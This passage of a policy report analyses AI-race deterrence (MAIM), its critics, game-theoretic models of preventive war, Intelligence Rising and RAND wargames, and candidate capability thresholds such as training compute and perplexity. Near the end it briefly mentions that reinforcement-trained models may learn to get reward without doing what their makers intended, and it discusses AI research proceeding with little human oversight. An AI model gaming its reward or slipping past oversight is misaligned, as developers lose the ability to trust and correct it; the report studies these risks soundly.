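In this theory, the only state with superintelligence could develop new weapons fast enough to dominate its rivals and perhaps disarm them. The rivals know this and would not trust a promise to use the technology peacefully. They would also suffer if the leader lost control of its AI. They could respond with sabotage, because frontier AI projects are easy to damage. The data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

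Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will sabotage any project that seems close to giving a rival dominance, and that each state will hesitate to start one because it expects this. They think this deterrence arises by default, without a treaty. The possible responses form an escalation ladder, from espionage, through covert interference with training and open cyberattacks, to physical damage to data centres.

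The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and calls it pre-emption, although strategists usually keep that word for a strike against an attack that seems imminent. Under MAIM, states threaten preventive attacks, because they fear what a rival will be able to do later.

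Most of the paper's proposals aim to make this situation less dangerous. Rivals should make clear which conduct would bring which response, and each should know that the other is ready to act. New data centres should be far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. States also need to see what happens inside them, because a data centre working on superintelligence may look from outside like one that runs a chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections and compare them to Open Skies. That precedent is not very encouraging, since Moscow rejected the original plan as spying.

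MAIM's main threshold, a tripwire in the terms used earlier, is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja single it out because it could turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close, while people would have little oversight of the systems being built. They hope MAIM will delay the recursion for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

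### The cost of seeing badly

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the United States and China are likely to misread each other's progress. A false alarm could start a conflict if, for example, Washington sabotaged Chinese data centres after seeing China stockpile advanced chips that were only meant for a national cloud service. American spies might also overlook a new model design that allowed China to reach superintelligence first.

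Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much, as DeepSeek's unexpectedly cheap R1 model suggested in 2025. Development is also spread over many laboratories and sites, and a breakthrough might come too fast for a rival to understand it in time. Spying to check on a rival's progress can easily become spying to copy it. Finally, under MAIM the leading state has a reason to understate its progress to avoid sabotage, whereas Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to deter an attack.

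Missing a real bid for superintelligence is worse for a state than attacking a harmless project, which makes attacks on harmless projects more likely. Suppose that one project in 50 is a real bid, and that a state's intelligence service flags 90 percent of real bids and 10 percent of other projects. Only about 16 percent of flagged projects are then real bids. But if missing a real bid is 19 times as bad as attacking a harmless project, the state should attack whenever the chance of a real bid is above 5 percent. It therefore attacks every flagged project, and about five in six of those projects are harmless. If inspections cut the share of harmless projects flagged from 10 percent to 1 percent, the state would attack about a quarter as many projects, and about a third of the attacks would be mistakes.

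Arnold does not reject MAIM but recommends watching more indicators and setting clear thresholds for action. A shared, visible threshold would be one way to do that, if states could measure it.

### Would rivals believe the threat?

Three researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, think MAIM has problems that better observation would not solve. Mazarr's 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. They also see no obvious point at which to attack, and think intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war. Each side would scrutinise the other with near-paranoia, producing what the three call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

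They add that the threat might fail even if rivals believed it. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, an attempt costs 5, and sabotage stops nine attempts in ten. The attempt is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 on average, compared with 0 for not trying. If sabotage also destroyed data centres worth 20 for other purposes, the average would fall by 0.9 × 20 to −13, and the state would hold back. To deter, sabotage therefore has to do damage beyond the project. That requires the upper steps of the ladder, where threats are hardest to believe when both states have nuclear weapons.

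Mazarr also points out that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use it to block the attack. MAIM would give a state close to superintelligence a reason to hurry.

### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

Hendrycks and Khoja answered these critics, and several others, in September 2025. They argue that many complaints about MAIM are really about the race to superintelligence. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would raise the risk of conflict even if nobody had thought of MAIM. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry and might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. In their view, MAIM sets some rules for an impulse that already exists. This is a fair answer to the claim that MAIM creates the danger. But a publicly threatened rival has more reason to hide and disperse its projects, which would make Arnold's two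 errors more common.

Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe a bid for total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They accept that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

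Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two other critics of MAIM, doubt that governments have the foresight to take aggressive measures against a rival's AI project. They also question whether a country only months ahead could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. They add that an intelligence recursion could quickly widen a small lead.

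Wildeford and Delaney also object that retaliation would be unreliable and that victims might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that neither problem matters, because sabotage disrupts a project whoever is responsible. Their reply works for a single act of sabotage but not for the escalation ladder as a whole, because a state that mistakes covert sabotage for an accident gets no warning that its rival is prepared to do worse.

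**Whether MAIM has to stop the race.** Even a state determined to build superintelligence would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow its research. Carrying on despite warnings and offers of talks would also reveal its intentions. In the example above, raising the cost of an attempt from 5 to 12 would turn the average gain of 5 into a loss of 2. But effective protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. If sabotage then stopped only eight attempts in ten, the average gain would be 8, more than the original 5.

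**Red lines.** Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does have a red line, the intelligence recursion, in which AI takes over AI research, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Courts likewise enforce vague standards such as "reasonable" conduct. The grid comparison is weaker on detection, because everyone would notice a national blackout, but a laboratory could hand over the last of its research to AI without anyone outside knowing. Vague lines also leave rivals room for lesser hostile acts. The Volt Typhoon hackers, for example, spent years inside American infrastructure without causing a blackout.

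David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. If those projections are wrong, they say, the same inspections could enforce an earlier line with a wider safety margin. But an earlier line would also catch more ordinary research, since companies already use AI agents for much of their engineering. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work.

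MAIM's proponents also argue that deterrence is a realistic route to verification. States will not readily admit inspectors without a strong reason, and they are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. Mutual vulnerability could provide both the reason and the means of enforcement. The history of the Cold War gives this argument some support, since the major agreements came after each side had learned that it could not escape retaliation. But those agreements protected each side's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on keeping the AI projects each state values open to attack.

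### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr starts from that difference. In his words, "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD." The peace held because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM instead makes the first strike a standing policy. He proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, with four parts:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and work together on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
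- **Intelligence.** The United States learns as much as it can about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and watches for misuse and loss of control.
- **Keeping pace.** It keeps investing so that it does not fall far enough behind to act out of desperation.
- **Resilience.** It protects its AI industry and the rest of society well enough that an attacker could not expect to get away with a surprise attack.

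The promises would be the weakest part of the strategy, as Mazarr partly accepts. A state gives up nothing by making one, so by Kydd's test for reassurance, a promise would be little evidence that it can be trusted. The strategy centres on resilience because resilience still works if the promises fail.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. They want to deter conflict over AI by making the American AI industry more resilient. Mueller was one of the three RAND critics of MAIM.

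The two camps therefore give opposite advice about data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want them visible and vulnerable, and warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would cause panic. Mazarr wants more intelligence about rivals, but he also wants to harden, disperse and conceal parts of the American AI industry. If China did the same with its own industry, each country would find it harder to see what the other had, and so to check whether it had crossed a shared threshold.

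The nuclear analogy does not settle which advice is better. Both states can have a protected missile force because it can punish an attacker but cannot win a war outright, whereas a protected AI project might let its owner win. Hardening an AI project would calm the rivalry only if the project could not bring sudden dominance, so Mazarr's strategy depends on gradual progress.

### Has AI progress been gradual in 2026?

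Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Biology and strategic decision-making may be too complex for greater intelligence to bring quick results. Discoveries also have to be tested and products manufactured. If this is right, there will be no single threshold and no moment at which one state can impose its will. The main danger would be a growing number of separate threats, such as engineered pathogens and attacks on infrastructure, and bombing a rival's data centres would not remove them.

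Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this view. American and Chinese models are still months apart, and neither country has a decisive lead. Progress is also uneven, as Kimi K3's strong general ranking and weaker hacking results showed.

But an uneven advance can include sudden jumps, as with Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws and AI's recent results in mathematics. A similar jump in a militarily important field could alarm a rival even if AI advanced slowly elsewhere.

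The evidence on AI's role in its own development is harder to interpret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, suggests that the work coding agents now do in AI engineering may be an early stage of self-reinforcing improvement. That role has grown gradually so far, which supports Mazarr's premise. But Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about a recursion, which begins when AI development no longer needs people. Evidence from 2026, when people were still needed, cannot show how fast that would go.

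Mazarr acknowledges that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. He wrote that neither government seemed to expect a sudden, decisive moment. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and Chinese experts saw a slower contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. In September, however, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese planners could reasonably take the slogan as a sign that Washington sees the contest as all or nothing.

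### What visibility cannot cure

Both camps want rivals to know more about each other but disagree about what should follow. A deeper objection applies to both. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asks why rational states ever fight, since war is costly and there should always be a settlement that both sides would prefer. He finds two main reasons why they might not reach it.

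The first is private information. Leaders know more than their rivals about their own strength and resolve, and they have reasons to lie about both to get a better deal, so talking may not correct a misjudgement. A verified threshold might, because it does not rely on a government's word. It would reveal less about resolve than about strength, and it would not show whether a threat of sabotage was real. Fearon notes that explaining how one would win a war can make winning less likely. Similarly, a state that proved it could sabotage a data centre would show its rival which weakness to fix.

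Fearon's second reason is a commitment problem, in which both states would prefer a deal to war but one of them would later have an incentive to break it. A coming shift in power creates this problem. In his model, a rising state has a chance p₁ of winning a war now and a higher chance p₂ from the next period on. The declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is what war would cost the declining state and δ is again the weight on the next period.

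Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. The rising state is about to obtain an AI system that will raise its chance of winning a war from 50 to 90 percent. The declining state would lose 0.5 by fighting. If it attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the full 1 this year. From next year, the rising state need offer only 0.05 a year to make fighting pointless, which is worth 0.45 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.45, so the declining state attacks.

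If the two states could split the stake equally for ever, each would get 5, and both would be better off than in a war. But the declining state knows that the rising state will want more than half once it is stronger. Fearon writes that preventive war occurs despite the states' agreement about relative power, and "in fact partially because of" it. The declining state may fight even if it expects a peace on worse terms rather than an attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait, in which the United States feared that Iraq would control enough oil to gain leverage over the American economy, not that Iraq would invade.

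A threshold can therefore prevent a war or start one, depending on what it reveals. Suppose the declining state in the example is unsure whether the new AI system will arrive next year, and expects the two sides to remain evenly matched if it doesn't. The state will wait if it puts the chance of arrival below about 15 percent. If it puts the chance at 20 percent, it will attack unless it gets a credible report that its rival is still far below the threshold. At 10 percent it will wait, but a report that its rival is about to cross the threshold would lead it to attack immediately.

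The result depends heavily on Mazarr's premise. Under the same formula, if the rising state's chance of winning grows from 50 to 90 percent by five points a year, the declining state never has a reason to attack, provided the rising state keeps making concessions, starting with about 90 percent of the stake in the first year. The declining state would accept even the sudden shift if war would cost it 4 or more, which is one reason why nuclear weapons make preventive war between the United States and China less likely. They offer less protection if a government believes its survival is threatened, because it will then accept a higher cost.

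*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two reasons to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more important one. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argues more generally that private information often explains long wars poorly. That makes sense, since the first battles should teach both sides a good deal about their strength.

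Fearon's work is more reassuring about another danger that Arnold describes, a spiral in which each government thinks it must strike because the other is about to. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but cannot trust each other not to shoot first. The advantage of striking first rules out every peaceful deal only if the difference it makes to the chance of winning is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war, as a share of what is in dispute. This cannot happen if those costs exceed the whole value of the stake, as they easily could in a nuclear war. Fearon did not find leaders reasoning purely in this way even in July 1914, when many saw a large advantage in striking first. He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

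### When states attack nuclear programmes

States have faced a similar decision about rivals trying to build nuclear weapons. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state that may be developing a bomb and a second that can only partly observe it. The second state tolerates the programme until it seems close to success, then attacks if the bomb would harm it more than a war would.

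In the version in Bas and Coe's appendix, the programme has an early and a final stage, and the watching state occasionally learns which one it has reached. If the state learns that the programme is still in the early stage, its suspicion falls to zero. If it learns that the programme is in the final stage, it attacks at once, provided a war is worthwhile. With no news, suspicion grows. Suppose an early-stage programme has a 20 percent chance each year of reaching the final stage, and a final-stage programme has a 10 percent chance each year of producing a bomb. By the appendix's formula, the chance that the programme is in its final stage is 18 percent after one year without news and 52 percent after four. The watching state may then attack a programme that is still in its early stage.

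A shared AI threshold would work like the news in this model. Regular confirmation that a rival is below the threshold would prevent mistaken attacks that a lack of news might cause, but confirmation that the rival had crossed it could trigger an attack.

The historical record fits the model. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe examined 219 cases. The chance of a preventive attack was about 6 percent when intelligence estimates put a bomb less than four years away, and 1.9 percent when they put it further off. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the first group. Attacks were rare even when a bomb seemed close, and the percentages imply at most 13 in total, so the threefold difference rests on few events. The difference in how often governments considered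 attacking is stronger evidence that the estimated time to a bomb affects their decisions.

Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring can encourage a state to seek nuclear weapons. Evidence that a programme has made little progress may make the watching state complacent, giving the other state a chance to finish a weapon unnoticed. For AI, the equivalent would be a laboratory that passed an inspection and crossed the threshold before the next one. Since AI models improve within months, a clean result would offer little assurance unless inspections were frequent.

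In these cases, the states seeking the bomb did not yet have it, whereas the United States and China could each answer an attack with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* weighs the risks of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. It argues that neither country is likely to go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not succeed.

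But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the paper argues that a state might take that risk again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. It argues that this is especially likely if there were clear evidence that the rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI. A threshold designed to make such a cycle visible would supply that evidence. Taiwan adds to the danger, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and the United States and China already disagree about its status.

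The paper also doubts the claim that China is racing to superintelligence. It cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the claim was created and spread almost entirely by Americans. Neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the early nuclear programmes, and Washington has allowed some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China. If neither government yet expects a sudden shift in power, the commitment problem has mostly yet to arise. A public threshold that both described as the point where dominance begins might lead them to expect such a shift.

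The paper recommends sharing research on AI safety, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This would reduce the risk of losing control of AI without changing the balance of power much, so it would do little for a state that fears being left behind.

Fearon's remedy is for the rising state to give away or limit some of its new strength. In the European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes compensated their rivals. The leader in AI could share computing power or the trained model. Giving rivals a copy of the model would be more convincing than a promise, because the leader could not take it back. But the leader could still build a better model, so a single transfer would not be enough. The states would have to agree on the transfers before the leader reached the threshold, since afterwards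 it would have less reason to offer them.

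## What people do in simulated AI races

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival that seems close to superintelligence, so the closest evidence comes from simulation games. Players act as the leaders of rival states or companies, learn something about the other side's progress and choose how to respond.

### Who played, and what they could see

The largest published set of simulated AI races comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours. Most had 8 to 12 players. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training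 to do so. The rest included insurance staff and student groups. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, eight online, seven in the United States and none in China.

There are four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team picks two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, without knowing what the others are choosing. It can keep either its actions or its research secret. A team's capability is its position on a "technology tree", which has two lanes of AI research rising through four levels. The top level is "radically transformative AI", which changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe, and if any team's system is unsafe, the game ends badly.

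Intelligence Rising therefore has a threshold that every team defines in the same way, but a team working in secret can approach it unseen.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and put everyone on the same side. By October 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders had played 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios. The sessions totalled more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players a session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts its total at "hundreds" of simulations. Many are not about a rival's lead. Sytsma's *Infinite Potential* (2026), for example, reports on 26 games about economic disruption.

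The scenario closest to this report's question is Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith ran six times (*Infinite Potential*, 2025). The players advise the American president, and nobody plays China. They first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then asks for government support, saying that it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI.

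### How players responded to a rival's lead

In "quite a few" games of Intelligence Rising, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from reaching the top level. In a typical case, the Chinese government and Tencent learned from published research or hacking that Alphabet was close, then launched a joint cyber operation to halt the project or steal the result. Some games ended in conventional war and a few in the use of nuclear weapons, but war never improved the outcome.

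Fearon's commitment problem seems to explain much of this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the trailing side will probably feel justified in attacking, because without a treaty protecting other states' autonomy, it could see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence. Even projects that had taken great care over safety provoked attacks, because the losing side feared living permanently under its rival's values, and proof that the leader's system was safe would not have removed that fear.

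The companies also almost always raced when all research was public. Similarly, in some of the models described earlier, rivals who know they are close cut corners on safety. But competitors can also use published research to catch up, and players may have been responding more to that opportunity than to learning where they stood. An announcement that a rival had crossed a threshold need not reveal its methods.

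One result from the games hints that visibility helps stability. Building up military forces was sometimes less destabilising than building up the ability to hack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest this could be because armies grow in public, while hacking tools can be developed in secret. Another explanation they offer is that players used hacking more freely because they thought it broke fewer norms.

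Stealing was among the most common responses in every version of the race. Late in a game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in hacking, so the research lead could change hands in a single turn. Victims who had neglected security often learned of the theft only near the end. Some thefts led to negotiations and others to further attacks. In other games, neither side reacted and both deployed their systems. Theft on this scale would be a serious problem for a shared threshold, because an accurate report that a rival was two levels behind would be out of date as soon as the rival copied the leader's model.

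Players rarely slowed down. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy top-level AI the option to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players already knew and cared about AI risk. Some games included an earlier pause, before anyone had reached AGI, and those games often ended better. The repeated-game models would predict this, since teams give up less by holding back while the prize is still distant.

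In Two Moonshots, players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

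The participants had all read the same intelligence reports, but they disagreed about the size of the prize and of the shared danger. In RAND's model, those two quantities determine whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Better information about China's capability would not have settled either disagreement.

### When a company announces the threshold

A threshold is also of little use if the party trying to reach it decides when it has been reached. In Two Moonshots, the American company announced that it had reached AGI while asking Washington for help. The players had to judge whether this was true, and whether China could finish in 12 months. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly for itself. They also disagreed about what AGI was, and their definitions affected how much time they thought was left to act.

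Intelligence Rising points to the same weakness inside governments. Companies' research usually moved faster than the government teams could follow, so ministers were still dealing with disinformation while companies were automating jobs or approaching the top level. American companies went behind their government's back much more often than Chinese ones. In such a world, Washington could assure Beijing in good faith that no American laboratory had crossed the threshold and be wrong. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that transparency laws could help, even if only government officials saw the information.

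Part of this result comes from the rules, which made companies pull ahead unless governments regulated them or invested in foresight. The rest comes from the players, who seldom did either in time, even though they repeatedly saw new capabilities bring new problems.

### Whether agreements survived

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, at least one team with substantial research resources usually defected. In one example, the team playing Microsoft signed a treaty not to advance the frontier until safety research was complete, then carried on in secret. To test an agreement, the facilitator could ask each party in private whether it would comply or try to defect. Cheating was harder if the parties had put more effort into verification.

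Many races ended in hurried negotiations that failed to satisfy both governments, and hasty deals often collapsed into cyberattacks or fighting in the closing minutes. Players had the best prospects when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and then agreed on a treaty with strict verification. Yet teams rarely prioritised audits of AI laboratories, even though most teams were deceiving someone.

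American elections were another source of doubt. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new president often abandoned the previous strategy, and other states stopped relying on American promises. This may reflect how players handled the role more than how Republican presidents would act, since even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

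Running the games led Gruetzemacher and colleagues to believe that a good outcome often requires states with opposing ideologies to guarantee each other's autonomy before either has the most advanced AI. They do not know how to make such a guarantee binding. If China promised to let Western states build their own systems later, something would have to stop it from breaking that promise once it was ahead. They think this would take technical restrictions inside the AI and inspectors to confirm that the restrictions were in place. The two sides would have to cooperate on their most sensitive technology to an unprecedented degree.

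Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that Intelligence Rising is implicitly zero-sum, which makes its high rate of cheating less informative. A team that sees its rival's gain as its own loss has little reason to keep a promise, even if it can monitor the other side well. If the United States and China are in an assurance game, agreements between them should hold better than those in the simulation.

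### What games can and cannot show

A game can bring out moves that an analyst working alone would overlook. A planner comparing two countries' research programmes might forget that the one behind in research could be ahead in hacking. Games also expose gaps in preparation. The Two Moonshots players stressed that Washington needed a framework for dealing with the companies that develop advanced AI. Girven says RAND's exercises are meant to prepare decision-makers, not to predict events.

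Simulated races are poor evidence of how often an outcome would occur in a real one. The executive summary of the Intelligence Rising study says races "often" lead the loser to use military action, while its detailed results say this happened in "quite a few games". Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) says "sometimes". A count would not help much, because the behaviour of students and AI researchers at a workshop doesn't show how likely a government is to attack.

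The study also relies heavily on three people who helped to design the game, decided during play whether improvised moves succeeded, and then recalled what had happened. A fourth author, who had not run any games, organised the exercise in which the three pooled their recollections. The facilitators filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games.

Some of the most alarming behaviour may come from the format. Players know roughly when a session will end, and in a repeated game a known last round removes the reason to hold back. This may partly explain the rush to deploy and attack in the final minutes. Players also don't suffer the consequences of a nuclear war they start, so starting one is an easier choice for them than for a real president.

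The players in these simulations were mostly Western, and they generally portrayed China's government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and more consistent. Chinese officials might play their own side differently. Two Moonshots had no Chinese team, so no one could respond to a recommendation to speed up. Such an exercise can show how Americans interpret a report about China, but not whether the two governments would each speed up in response to the other.

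### Testing a visible threshold directly

Testing whether a shared, visible threshold would calm a rivalry requires what game designers call an "alternative conditions" game, in which different groups play the same scenario with one feature changed. Organisers would randomly assign groups to two versions. In the first, teams would learn about each other only from public moves and spying, as in Intelligence Rising. In the second, the facilitator would also tell every team immediately when any team crossed an agreed capability level. Fixed rules would decide whether attacks succeeded, so that the facilitator's expectations could not influence the result.

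A third version could give each team the same news privately, without saying that the others had it too. Comparing this version with the public announcement would show whether common knowledge of the news has any effect beyond each team knowing it privately. The organisers should also vary the starting gap between teams, since the formal models give different results for rivals that are level and those that are far apart.

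Neither the Intelligence Rising study nor the Two Moonshots report makes such a comparison. Military colleges and think tanks leave much of their wargaming unpublished, so someone may have run one privately.

Testing whether a visible threshold reduces attacks would take many games. Suppose the side that is behind attacks in 40 percent of games without a visible threshold and in 20 percent of games with one. Twenty games of each kind would produce about eight attacks without the threshold and four with it, but even if the threshold had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that big about 30 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 percent significance level would take about 80 games of each kind, or roughly 740 hours of play at the average length of an Intelligence Rising game. RAND has run hundreds of shorter sessions, so an experiment of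 this size seems feasible, although each session would need a second team to play China.

Even then, the experiment would test an ideal threshold, because the facilitator always knows which level each team has reached. So some groups should receive reports that are occasionally late or wrong, and be told that this can happen.

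## Whether an AI capability threshold can be measured and checked

Unlike the facilitator of a simulated race, rival governments would have to agree on a measure of AI capability, apply it to each other's secret systems, and trust the result. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, perplexity, the length of the tasks a model can complete, and tests for specific dangerous abilities.

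### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before they start, so a rule can apply before a dangerous model exists. The largest training runs also need so many chips that they are hard to hide. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation the models used, and warned that a 10^26 threshold would miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since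 June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 instead.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring chips. Another user replied that "most" still allows Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If so, a 10^26 line would catch the leading model of the moment and miss the ones just behind it.

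A lower training-compute threshold covers more models but is harder to monitor. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A developer needs about 32,000 of these chips and about 45 megawatts of power to carry out 10^26 operations in three months. For 10^25 operations, 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts are enough, and a site of that size looks like an ordinary commercial data centre. Either threshold would also have to keep falling. If training efficiency tripled every year, developers could make the same model with a tenth of the computing after about two years.

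A rival cannot observe training compute directly. Laboratories keep their figures secret for commercial reasons, and satellite photographs do not show what a data centre's chips are doing.

### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and perplexity measures how well it predicts text that was not in its training data. Suppose a test text has three tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, and perplexity is the cube root of its inverse, 64, which is 4. A model that gave equal probability to four tokens at every step, one of them correct, would also have a perplexity of 4. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or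 loss, which is 1.39 for a perplexity of 4 and 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI measures loss on a sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, reportedly began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. On the usual logarithmic scale, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the later model.

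Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published these figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that all developers should use the measure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for laboratories to slow down together. That left open how to measure the pace, a question raised in KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. They would also check each other's safety claims, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026).

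Perplexity is attractive as a threshold measure partly because it keeps falling long after models have mastered ordinary tests. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4 percent for GPT-4 in 2023. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93 percent by answering correctly. A threshold set on that exam would have been useless within a few years.

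On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They backed perplexity as the measure. They also wrote that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September and that this had hurt its competitive position. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty for breaking the rules. Without a specific limit, a rival government would have nothing to verify yet.

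#### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures, but he objected that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code, and none of that improvement shows up in the loss.

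Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese column on Kaplan's reply, gives more of the figures.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
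| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss would push laboratories to use more reinforcement learning. That could make models more dangerous as well as more capable, because a model trained this way may learn to get the reward without doing what its makers wanted.

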